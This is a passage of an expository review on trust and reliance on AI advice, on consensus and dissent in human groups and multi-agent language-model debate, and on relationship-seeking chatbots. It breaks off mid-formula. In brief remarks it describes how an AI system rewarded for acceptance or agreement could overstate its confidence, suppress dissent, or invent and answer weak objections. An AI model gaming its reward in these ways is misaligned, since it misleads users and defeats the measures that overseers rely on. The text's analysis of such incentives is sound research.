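Citizens can trust a government too much or too little, just as an investor can with her partners. In *In Praise of Skepticism*, Norris (2022) compares people's trust in governments with indicators of how competent, honest and impartial those governments are. She calls people cynical if they underestimate a government's performance and credulous if they overestimate it. Sceptical judgments are reasonably accurate predictions based on past performance and safeguards against dishonesty. In this sense, someone who trusts a good government and someone who distrusts a corrupt one are both sceptics, although they would give opposite answers in a survey about trust.

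Norris writes in *The Cultural Roots of Democratic Backsliding* that the book's conclusions draw on surveys of more than 650,000 people in over 100 societies across four decades. She attributes cynicism and credulity to cultural biases, poor cognitive skills and information echo chambers. Echo chambers matter for social media because a feed partly determines what people can learn about their government. If a feed demotes accurate reports that a mayor took bribes, residents may keep trusting her when she no longer deserves it. They would score high on trust, but in Norris's terms the feed would have made them credulous.

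Norris has an advantage over Butler and colleagues because she compares trust with separate evidence about the institutions. But that evidence covers several qualities, while a typical survey question yields a single number. A government may run hospitals well but give building contracts to ministers' relatives. A citizen who gives it a middling score may have judged both correctly, or may know nothing about either. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to ask about competence and honesty separately and compare each answer with evidence about that quality.

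## Trust in AI systems and reliance on their advice

Researchers can measure an AI adviser's trustworthiness more directly than a government's. They can ask it questions with known answers, count how often it is right, and compare the result with how much people trust it. John Lee and Katrina See set out the reasoning behind this comparison in *Trust in Automation* (2004). They argued that trust should be calibrated, meaning that it should match what a system can and cannot do. People who trust a system too much misuse it by depending on it where it fails, while those who trust it too little don't use it when it could help them (disuse). Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) use Lee and See's account in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* to argue that lessons on machine learning should also teach people how far to trust it.

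But trust can match a system's capability on average while people still follow the wrong advice and reject the right advice.

### An attitude and an act

Trust in an AI system is an attitude, while reliance is the act of following its advice. A nurse may distrust her hospital's software and still follow its advice because the hospital requires her to. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

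How much people trust an AI only loosely predicts how much they rely on its advice. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's answers to a trust questionnaire explained about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with an AI's advice.

An older experiment shows how far the two can diverge. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants made a first guess, saw an AI's answer with a confidence score, and then made a final decision. The researchers programmed the answers in advance so that 70% were right for every participant, but randomly assigned people to see confidence scores that averaged 60%, 70% or 80%.

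| Average confidence shown | Adoption rate of the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 6.5 |
| 70% | 57.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% | 69.6% | 7.2 |

The three groups reported similar levels of trust, so a designer who measured only trust would have missed a large difference in behaviour. The gain in accuracy was also highest in the middle group. This is better evidence than the income surveys that more can be worse, because people were randomly assigned the scores they saw. However, Li and colleagues varied the confidence people saw, not their trust, and three levels are too few to locate a turning point.

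The experiment also suggests that a system rewarded for how often people accept its advice could raise its score by overstating its confidence. Participants who saw an average confidence of 80% instead of 70% adopted the advice almost 13 percentage points more often, although the advice was no better.

### Why a matching average is not enough

Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 80 of them. The user accepts 80 of the AI's answers, chosen at random. Her acceptance rate equals the AI's accuracy, so her reliance looks perfectly calibrated.

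On average, 64 of the 80 answers she accepts are right, as are 16 of the 20 she rejects. She therefore ends up with 68 right answers, 64 from the AI and 4 of her own where the AI was wrong. If she had accepted everything, she would have had 80. If she could recognise the AI's 20 mistakes, she would have 100, and her acceptance rate would still be 80%.

If an objective rewarded users for accepting advice as often as it is correct, this user would get the highest score whether she got 68 answers right or 100. Someone who accepted everything and got 80 right would score lower.

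### Two ratios

To measure reliance properly, researchers have to look at individual decisions. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. They measure it with two ratios. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of people's own mistakes that they correct when the AI gives them the right answer:

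$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases with a wrong first answer, right advice and a right final answer}}{\text{cases with a wrong first answer and right advice}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right answers that people keep when the AI's advice is wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases with a right first answer, wrong advice and a right final answer}}{\text{cases with a right first answer and wrong advice}}$$

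Both ratios require questions with known answers, and people have to give a first answer before they see the advice. The ratios leave out cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's advice are both right or both wrong. If someone already agrees with the AI, researchers can't tell whether she relied on it. Requiring a first answer also limits what the ratios can show about everyday use, where many people consult an AI before they have formed a view.

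The user who accepts 80 answers at random corrects 64 of her 80 mistakes, for a RAIR of 0.8. She keeps 4 of her 20 right answers, for an RSR of 0.2. Anyone who switches at random with probability $p$ has a RAIR of $p$ and an RSR of $1 - p$, so the two always add up to 1. If an intervention only makes this user more willing to accept advice, her RAIR rises and her RSR falls by the same amount.

If RAIR and RSR add up to more than 1, a person accepts right advice more readily than wrong advice. But a sum of 1 doesn't prove that she can't tell them apart, because a user who recognises good advice but never changes her mind has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1.

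### What the user could have known

Some of the AI's mistakes may be impossible to spot. Suppose each of the 100 questions comes with a photo, and the AI is right on 72 of the 80 clear photos but only 8 of the 20 blurred ones. An attentive user follows the AI on the clear photos and keeps her own answer on the blurred ones. She gets 72 right on the clear photos and 12 on the blurred ones, for a total of 84. By the usual definitions, she over-relies on the AI 8 times and under-relies on it 8 times, even though nobody who knows only whether a photo is clear could do better.

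Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, built a benchmark that takes this into account. They assume that a person forms her own prediction, sees the AI's recommendation and then chooses one of the two. Her reliance level is how often she chooses the AI's answer when the two differ:

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

Here $a$ is her final answer, $y^{AI}$ is the AI's recommendation and $y^{H}$ is her own prediction. They then compare four scores, which in this example are numbers of right answers:

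- $R_0$ is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI and always following the human. Here it is 80.
- $R$ is the score of an ideal user who knows how likely each side is to be right, given everything the real user can see. Here it is 84.
- $R^m$ is the score of an ideal user who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real user does.
- $B$ is the real user's score.

The difference $\Delta = R - R_0$ is the most that anyone could gain by choosing between human and AI case by case. Here it is only 4 answers. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

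$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m}{\Delta} \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m - B}{\Delta}$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong questions.

| User | RAIR | RSR | $R^m$ | $B$ | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80 answers at random | 0.8 | 0.2 | 84 | 68 | 0 | 4 |
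| Accepts everything | 1 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| Accepts answers on clear photos only | 0.9 | 0.6 | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 |

The user who accepts the AI's advice at random relies on it exactly as often as she should. She loses 16 answers entirely because she does not distinguish its good advice from its bad advice, and she would still not know which photos to doubt if she trusted it more or less overall.

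Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because they led people to over-rely on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than the ideal user would have, but this reduced their performance very little. They fell short of the ideal user mostly because they accepted the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

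This finding depends on an assumption about what the ideal user could know. In their main calculation, Guo and colleagues treat each question's outcome as fully predictable, which may count bad luck as poor discrimination. They report reaching the same conclusions with a more cautious benchmark that groups similar cases together. The framework also limits people to two answers, their own and the AI's, although advice sometimes helps people think of a third.

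### The same behaviour, 16% or 80%

Researchers have not settled on one measure of whether people rely on AI appropriately. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured this. Ten compared people's final decisions with the correctness of the advice, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two measured how far the AI swayed people's decisions for better or worse.

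Even measures with the same name can differ. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of right first answers that people change to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by all initial disagreements. Other researchers divide by only the cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong. In 100 disagreements, the user who accepts at random is right at first in 20 and changes 16 of those answers to wrong ones. Her over-reliance is 16% by the first definition and 80% by the second. A designer who took a target of "below 20%" from a study that used the second definition, but measured over-reliance by the first, could approve a system that misleads people in most of the cases in which they were right and it was wrong.

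The review also shows how narrow the evidence is. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, mostly online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Most looked at one-off interactions, so they show little about how reliance changes as people get to know a system. They also mostly used questions with a fixed right answer, which many chatbot requests don't have.

### Expert quiz teams

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) held two tournaments of quizbowl, an academic trivia competition, to study experts doing something they knew well. The 23 experienced players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI agents. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best. On bonus questions, each team agreed on its own answer before seeing answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The team then gave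 a final answer.

The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, compared with 59.4% for a randomly chosen AI teammate and 81.7% for the final answers. Someone who always knew which of the two AIs to pick would have reached 77.6%. In 5.5% of cases, teams found the right answer although neither they nor the AIs had it at first.

Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help by keeping a wrong answer when an AI offered the right one, and were misled in 1.7% of the cases in which their first answer was right. These rates make reliance look better than it was because they exclude a common mistake, replacing one wrong answer with another, which counts as neither over-reliance nor under-reliance. When teams didn't know the answer and had to work out which AI to trust, they chose correctly 83.3% of the time.

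The averages also hide how much depended on whether an AI agreed with the team:

| Team's first answer | What the AIs did | Cases | Teams that made the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | One AI repeated the mistake and the other was right | 31 | 64.5% kept the wrong answer |
| Wrong | Neither AI repeated the mistake | 967 | 2.0% kept the wrong answer |
| Right | At least one AI agreed | 604 | 0.5% switched to a wrong answer |
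| Right | Neither AI agreed | 62 | 12.9% switched to a wrong answer |

By these figures, about half of missed opportunities came from just 31 cases in which an AI confirmed a team's mistake. When teams were right but neither AI supported them, they gave up the right answer about one time in eight.

Some of the numbers should be read with caution. The cases in the table add up to 1,664, although Gor and colleagues report only 1,440 decisions. They also write that teams were misled more than 10% of the time when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, but their detailed results show no team misled when the AIs agreed. The closest figure is the 12.9% for teams that neither AI supported.

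In another part of the game, the AIs could answer on their own unless a team had muted them. A team had to make this decision before seeing the AI's answer, so it could judge the AI only by its record and the topic. Trust that matches an AI's average accuracy is much more useful for this kind of decision than for judging individual answers. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on. But teams made 73% of their muting decisions later than would have been best, often after the AI had already lost them points.

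### Which interventions improve discrimination?

A good intervention makes people accept correct advice more often without accepting more incorrect advice, or reject incorrect advice more often without rejecting more correct advice. If people accept both kinds more often, or both less often, the intervention may only have changed how much they trust the AI.

Explanations often have this problem. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations improved people's decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, with no clear benefit overall. Raees and Papangelis list two common types, explanations that show similar examples and explanations that highlight the features behind an answer, as having no effect on appropriate reliance. They list displays of the AI's uncertainty the same way. Each entry rests on only one to three studies, so a better design could still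 help. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study of gig drivers who used an AI tool to estimate their earnings, found that different ways of presenting uncertainty did not affect trust and reliance uniformly.

Warning people that an AI is overconfident can make them accept wrong advice less often but reject right advice more often. Li and colleagues repeated their photo experiment with another 126 people, told them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice photos. Among people with an overconfident AI, 74% recognised the problem, compared with 26% in the earlier experiment. Their misuse rate, which tracks acceptance of wrong advice, fell from 41.3% to 31.6%. But their disuse rate, which tracks rejection of right advice, rose from 73.2% to 80.4%, and their gain in accuracy didn't improve significantly. They learned that the AI's confidence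 scores were too high, but they also became warier of its answers, which were as accurate as before.

The evidence on cognitive forcing, which requires people to engage with a problem before they decide, is mixed. Raees and Papangelis count it among the interventions that help. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, note that it reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. An experiment that measured only over-reliance would make cognitive forcing look better than it is, and Raees and Papangelis criticize researchers for paying too little attention to under-reliance.

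Rewarding people for accuracy may not be enough either. In the second study of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice lowered people's accuracy by 17.6 percentage points when nothing was at stake, and raising the stakes did not detectably change this loss. The size of the loss must depend on how often the advice was wrong, so it is weak evidence about AI advice in general. People with access to the advice also suspended judgment less often and were more confident in their answers. Measures that count only acceptance and rejection would miss the drop in suspended judgment, although "I don't know" is often the best response to doubtful advice.

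Better evidence supports showing people where an AI is likely to be right. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People who saw the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap explaining its answers, and a similar reliance loss. This is surprising, because a single accuracy figure is the same for every review. Perhaps people who know that an AI is usually right overrule it only when they are very sure of themselves. However, the AI was so much better than the participants at this task that even an ideal user would have gained little by overruling it.

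The quiz teams also seem to have learned to tell good AI advice from bad. When their AI teammates disagreed, they picked the right one 27.1% of the time early in the tournament and 75.0% by the end. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Teams were also drawn to explanations with quotation marks or wording similar to the question, though these were weak signs that an answer was right. The explanations were not assigned at random, and teams chose new AI teammates during the tournament, so better teammates or easier questions may account for some of the improvement.

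Designers can also improve the confidence scores that a system shows. In the first photo experiment, people gained most when the AI's average confidence matched its accuracy. But Li and colleagues define a well-calibrated AI by this average alone, so an AI that is right 70% of the time would meet their definition if it showed 70% beside every photo. Its users could not tell from the scores which answers to doubt. They could if it showed 90% beside answers that are right nine times in ten and 50% beside those that are right half the time.

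## Consensus and the loss of disagreement

A user who doubts one AI's answer can put the same question to four others, and will probably feel reassured if all five agree. That reassurance is often justified, but the five may share a fault, or they may have settled on the first decent answer and stopped looking for a better one. If they could see each other's answers, some may have given in without good reason. Groups of people agree for the same bad reasons, and an objective that rewards agreement rewards it equally whether the reasons are good or bad.

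### Unanimous and wrong

Suppose the police ask witnesses to a robbery to pick the robber out of a line-up. Other evidence puts the chance that the suspect is guilty at 50%. Each witness picks him half the time if he is guilty and one time in ten if he is innocent. There is also a 1% chance that the line-up is faulty, perhaps because he is the only man in it with a beard, and then every witness picks him whether or not he did it. If all $n$ witnesses pick him, the probability that he is guilty is

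$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.5^n + 0.01}{(0.99 \times 0.5^n + 0.01) + (0.99 \times 0.1^n + 0.01)}$$

| Unanimous witnesses | Probability of guilt if faults were impossible | Probability of guilt | Probability that the line-up is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 82% | 3% |
| 2 | 96% | 93% | 7% |
| 3 | 99% | 92% | 14% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 80% | 39% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 52% | 95% |

When witnesses pick the same suspect from a line-up, the second identification strengthens the case a great deal, but after the fifth the case is weaker than it was after the first. Ten witnesses at a sound line-up would all pick a guilty man less than once in a thousand times, whereas at a faulty one they would all pick the suspect every time. If all ten pick him, that is therefore a sign that the line-up was faulty, and a faulty line-up gives no evidence about guilt.

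The suspect is more likely to be guilty if four of the five witnesses pick him (99.7%) than if all five do (80%), because a faulty line-up of this kind makes every witness pick him, so a single dissent rules it out. The same would hold, by a smaller margin, if a faulty line-up gave each witness only a 90% chance of picking him (98% against 86%).

In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues calculated how additional unanimous witnesses can make a suspect's guilt less likely. They took witnesses' error rates from an experiment in which people watched a simulated crime, including a 48% chance of missing a guilty suspect. If one line-up in 100 is faulty, the probability of guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one in 10,000 is faulty, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

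The idea that unanimity can be suspect is much older than the mathematics behind it. The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, tried most capital cases with 23 judges and acquitted any defendant whom all of them voted to condemn. Gunn and colleagues show that this rule makes statistical sense under reasonable assumptions, though they concede that judges who talk to each other don't reach independent verdicts.

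Unanimity isn't always suspicious. If witnesses pick a guilty man 99 times in 100, ten of them will usually all pick him, and the probability of guilt stays at about 99% as the number who agree rises from three to ten. The problem arises where honest opinions ought to vary, and it grows with the chance of a shared fault. If one line-up in ten is faulty, the probability of guilt in the original example never exceeds 75%. Copies of one language model have the same training, so they probably share many more faults than separate witnesses do.

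Agreement also loses its value as evidence when somebody manufactures it. An investigator who wants more agreement can let ten witnesses talk to each other until they all repeat the first one's identification, but the ten identifications then provide no more evidence than the first did alone.

### Groups that settle too soon

In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria. Most researchers then gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers and concentrated on stomach acid. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. In 2005 Robin Warren and Barry Marshall received a Nobel Prize for discovering that this bacterium is the main cause of peptic ulcers. Nobody had behaved unreasonably, but researchers agreed so completely that few were still doing work that could have revealed the mistake.

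*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) describes and tests a model of such communities built by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. In one version, doctors choose between an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that, unknown to them, works 50.1% of the time. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she thinks is better. She then updates her belief using her own results and those of the doctors she is in touch with. Patients who take the old drug provide no information about the new one, so if every doctor comes to prefer the old drug, they get no more evidence about the new one and never correct their mistake.

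The two drugs are so similar that, about 46% of the time, the better one works for fewer than 500 of a doctor's 1,000 patients. If every doctor sees every result, an unlucky run can lead them all to abandon the new drug at once. A few are more likely to keep using it long enough to show that it works if each doctor hears from only two neighbours. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better drug.

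Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with other parameter values, and most of this advantage vanished. With six doctors, the sparse network was right only about 2 percentage points more often when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and the advantage was effectively zero when the drug worked 53% of the time or more. At 53%, a round of 1,000 patients makes the new drug look worse than the old one only about 3% of the time, so there are few misleading results for a sparse network to contain. With 100 doctors and the original two drugs, the fully connected group chose the better one in 99.12% of simulations and the sparse group in 100%. But the sparse group took 1,977 rounds on average to agree, compared with 20 for the connected group.

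They conclude that cutting lines of communication is poor advice for real communities, since a group can get the same benefit sooner by collecting more data or testing both options. But one of Zollman's results did hold up across the models, namely that groups do better if their members disagree for a while before agreeing.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman had described a similar trade-off in 2007, using simulated agents that copied better solutions from their neighbours. Well-connected groups did better than poorly connected ones in the short run but worse in the long run, because a good solution that spreads quickly ends the search for a better one. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer later tested the idea on people in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (2018). They asked groups of three to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map, and gave each person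 17 attempts at each map. They randomly assigned each group's members to see one another's routes after every attempt, after every third attempt, or never.

| Contact | Trials in which the group found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Average quality of routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 | High |
| Intermittent | 48.3% | 27.5 | High |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 | Lower |

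People in constant contact copied each other's good routes, which raised the average, but they explored less and found the best route less often. People with no contact explored most, but many were stuck with poor routes. Groups in intermittent contact had the advantages of both. Even the person with the best route in a group improved most after seeing the others' worse ones, probably because those contained good stretches that the best route lacked.

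The experiment doesn't establish a full inverted U, because the difference between intermittent contact and no contact in finding the shortest route could be due to chance. It also changed agreement only indirectly, by varying how often people saw each other's work. Still, random assignment makes the experiment much stronger evidence than a comparison of harmonious and quarrelsome companies would be.

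In a second set of trials, people could reload their own best route with one click, and the three kinds of group found the shortest route about equally often, in 38% to 39% of trials. A saved solution seems to discourage exploration in much the same way as a colleague's solution does. Software that separates people for a while may therefore achieve little if it also keeps their current best answer on the screen.

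### Agreement in public, dissent in private

Sometimes a group only appears to have settled on an answer. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants judged which of three lines matched a fourth. Before a participant answered, several other people, secretly working for Asch, gave the same wrong answer aloud. Participants repeated it about a third of the time, although people who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. Participants conformed much less if just one other person gave the right answer or if they could write their own answers privately, which means that many of those who conformed in public had not changed their minds.

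A count of public agreement includes both people who were persuaded and people who gave in. It puts two different things on one scale, as a measure that combined diligence with compulsive checking would. Suppose six members of a ten-person committee favour a plan and four oppose it, but three of the four stay quiet. Someone who counts objections will record 90% agreement when the real figure is 60%. If the chair becomes more intimidating and the fourth opponent also falls silent, measured agreement rises to 100% even though no one has changed their mind.

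When opponents stay silent, the group also loses the thinking their objections would have prompted. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that people who hear a persistent minority tend to consider more possibilities and reach better solutions, even when the minority is wrong. In an experiment she and her colleagues published in 2001, sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking than people playing devil's advocate. A manager who appoints someone to object at every meeting may therefore get only part of the benefit.

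Outside the laboratory, *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 200,000 Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. Politically divided teams of editors had written better articles, according to software that rates article quality. The study estimated each editor's politics, on a scale from −1 to 1, from how much text they had added to articles on American conservatism and American liberalism. It measured how divided each article's team was by the variance of its editors' scores.

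For political articles, one extra unit of variance in a team's politics multiplied the odds of a higher quality rating by about 18.6. The multiplier is large because a whole unit is the difference between a team in complete agreement and one split evenly between the two extremes. Among all editors of political articles the variance was only 0.04, and a difference of that size would raise the odds by about 12%. The estimates of editors' politics were rough. They correlated at 0.35 with the party preferences of the 28 American editors whose survey answers the researchers could compare.

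Editors' discussions of each article suggest how division might help. Divided teams had longer arguments, with less abuse and fewer topics. They also appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules, such as the requirement for a neutral point of view. Shi and colleagues looked for a level at which division starts to harm quality. Their fitted curve turned down only within the most divided 5% of teams, and among those teams quality neither rose nor fell significantly with division.

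Editors choose what to work on, so those willing to work with opponents may be better editors to begin with. Wikipedia is also an unusual setting because it has one article per topic, so opponents can't each write their own, and administrators can lock pages and ban people. Editors described bitter conflicts, often ending in a ban, when a lone editor challenged a like-minded group. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023), which compares the Serbo-Croatian Wikipedias, also treats political division among Serbian editors as a strength. But neither study shows that division would help a group without rules like Wikipedia's.

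### What consensus is good for

Groups often have to act while some members still object. A hospital must choose a treatment this week, and a team of engineers must settle on one design. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) notes that mechanisms for keeping scientists' approaches diverse can do harm if they stop a field from agreeing quickly on a successful theory. In the drug model, doctors in the sparse network of 100 needed almost 100 times as many rounds to agree, and some patients received the worse drug in the meantime.

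Agreement can also carry a lot of information. In the line-up, two witnesses who had not spoken to each other raised the probability of guilt from 50% to 93%. People who agree after open argument are no longer independent, but their agreement is valuable because critics have had the chance to find the mistakes. If a proposal's fiercest opponent changes her mind after a month of argument, that is better evidence for it than the approval of ten people who never looked for a flaw.

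A group can reach a final decision without everyone agreeing. A court can decide a case five to four and publish the dissenting judges' reasons, so that later judges know which arguments the majority rejected. A designer who wants a group to reach a decision can give it a deadline and a voting rule. Rewarding the group for unanimity adds pressure to agree without making the decision any more final.

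### AI mediators

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of an AI system with agreement as its direct objective. Members of a group first write their opinions on a question of public policy. A language model then drafts several statements that might represent the whole group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system simulates a vote to choose one statement, the members criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

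Across experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and more informative. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The ratings are some evidence that the system did not produce platitudes, as one that maximises approval might. The revised statements also included minority views, probably because members could criticise each draft.

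But a statement that everybody endorses can still be wrong. The system optimises predicted approval, and a group that shares a mistaken belief about crime or taxes will approve of a statement that repeats it. A fall in division also does not show that division was too high. If mediators like this one became common, thousands of separate groups discussing the same question might all receive similar drafts from the same model. Each group could then seem to confirm the others' conclusions, much as the ten witnesses in a faulty line-up confirm each other.

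### Debates among language models

Developers also use agreement to improve AI systems' answers. In multi-agent debate, several language models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. According to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), early work by Du and colleagues found that debate improved reasoning and factual accuracy, but Choi and colleagues later found no significant difference between debate and independent answers once they controlled for how the system combined the answers.

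Much of what looks like persuasion between AI models is a model changing its answer without any influence from the others. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, questions on which models had disagreed. In 37% of cases, a copy changed its answer on a second try without seeing the others' answers. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29.3% changed to another copy's answer once the model saw what the others had chosen. So out of every 100 answers, 37 would have changed anyway and about 18 changed because of peers.

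Some of those 18 changes corrected a mistake, some introduced one, and some replaced one wrong answer with another. When a peer had the right answer, corrections outnumbered harmful changes. But the majority vote was no more accurate when the models read each other's full reasoning than when each reconsidered alone, and sharing the reasoning used 57% more text. Hao and colleagues conclude that convergence is an ambiguous sign of value.

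Smaller models seem to follow a rule that Asch's participants did not. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) presented a model with seven peers and varied how many were allies who opposed the wrong answer. The table shows how often models went along with the wrong answer.

| Allies among seven peers | Small models (up to 4 billion parameters) | Medium models (7 to 14 billion) | Large models (27 billion or more) |
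|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

A single ally greatly reduced conformity among Asch's participants but not in small and medium models, whose conformity fell sharply only as the allies approached a majority. These models seem to follow the majority, so a debate among them would tend to amplify whatever most of them thought at the start, including a shared mistake. Large models conformed less throughout, and each additional ally reduced their conformity further. This is a reason to expect less of this problem in the best current systems, although only four of the twelve models compared were large.

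*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found similar majority pressure in logical reasoning tasks. Agents that began in a correct majority almost always stayed right, but majority pressure made agents less able to correct themselves independently. A debate's success depended on whether the agents could overturn a wrong consensus, and weaker models were worse at judging which opinions should prevail.

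A model that switches to the majority's answer may also still contain the information behind its first answer. *Silent Dissent* (Ni, 2026) tested this by examining models' internal activity at the moment they answered, looking for the "bridge", an intermediate fact on which an answer rests. If a question asks for the capital of the country where a certain river rises, the bridge is the country. In three open-weight models, agents that had adopted the majority's answer still represented the bridge to their original one. In Qwen3.5-4B, the bridge ranked among the top 100 candidate words 85 percentage points more often than a control did. In the other two models, the differences were 22 and 24 points.

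Ni infers that stated consensus can overstate agreement among such agents. The comparison with Asch's participants is limited, because the agents also represented the bridge to the majority's answer, and a model that represents both isn't necessarily concealing a preference for one. A simpler result from the same work may matter more to designers. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't, so a developer rewarded for agreement could increase it by deleting that answer from what the model sees.

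Debate between models can also remove the disagreement that helps people see which answers to check. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that a single round can be enough to do this. Suppose five models independently answer 100 questions. They agree on 80 and get 4 of those wrong. They split on the other 20, and the majority is wrong on 10. The majority vote is right 86 times. If a person checks the 20 disputed answers and corrects the mistakes, the total rises to 96. Now suppose the models debate first, agree on every answer and get 88 right. That is better than the 86 from voting, but the person no longer knows where to look for the 12 mistakes. In the quiz tournament described in the previous section, an AI that agreed with a team's wrong answer likewise removed the team's main reason to reconsider it.

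### What to measure instead

A designer can learn more from how a group reached agreement than from how much its members agree. The easiest improvement is to collect everyone's answer before they see anyone else's. Those first answers show how much people agreed before they could influence each other, and they give a baseline for judging what the discussion added. Hao and colleagues recommend a similar standard for debates among language models, asking what information from peers contributes to the group's final answer.

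Asking people for a second private answer after the discussion would expose hidden dissent. Suppose a panel of 12 splits 7 to 5 in private, discusses the question and then votes 12 to 0 in public. If a second private ballot is 9 to 3, the discussion persuaded two people and silenced three. An objective based on the public vote would reward the system that ran the discussion for persuading all five. People can also use private ballots to avoid defending their views, so the panel would still need an open discussion between the two ballots.

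The system could also record each objection, whether anyone answered it, and whether the person who raised it accepts that the answer addresses the point, even if she doesn't change her vote. A group in which three people still disagree after the others have answered their arguments may be better off than a unanimous group that heard no objections. For decisions where opinions ought to vary, as in the line-up, Gunn and colleagues argue that a rule requiring a minimum level of agreement may also need an upper limit, above which somebody looks for a shared fault before accepting the result.

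These measures can go wrong as well. If a system is rewarded for every answered objection, it can invent weak objections and answer them, which would take up the group's time. More objections aren't always better either, especially when someone keeps repeating the same point. It would be safer to count only objections that members raise themselves, group repeated ones together, and let the person who raised an objection decide whether it has been answered. A stubborn objector could still withhold her approval indefinitely, so the group also needs a rule for deciding without it.

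## Emotional engagement with AI systems

In a 2025 survey, a third of British adults said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Most of them used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT rather than a companion app. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey, which came at the start of a month-long experiment on how people respond to chatbots that try to form a bond with them.

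Kirk and colleagues set a chatbot's warmth at five levels, randomly assigned people to these levels and followed the participants for four weeks. This gives a dose-response curve, which shows an outcome at several chosen levels of exposure. The dose here is the chatbot's behaviour, and the researchers measured people's emotional engagement separately. Research on trust and consensus mostly lacks this kind of evidence. Butler and colleagues compared the incomes of people who already differed in trust, and Li and colleagues varied an AI's displayed confidence over only three levels.

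### Setting the warmth of a chatbot

Kirk and colleagues call a chatbot relationship-seeking if it jokes, shows a personality, expresses simulated emotions or claims to have had human experiences. It also reveals more about "itself" over time and signals that it is invested in the relationship.

They controlled this behaviour with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. A steering vector is another list of the same length, and adding it to the activations at one layer changes the model's replies in a particular way. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on thousands of pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one reserved. They adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made reserved ones more likely. A multiplier $\lambda$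 then sets the dose:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

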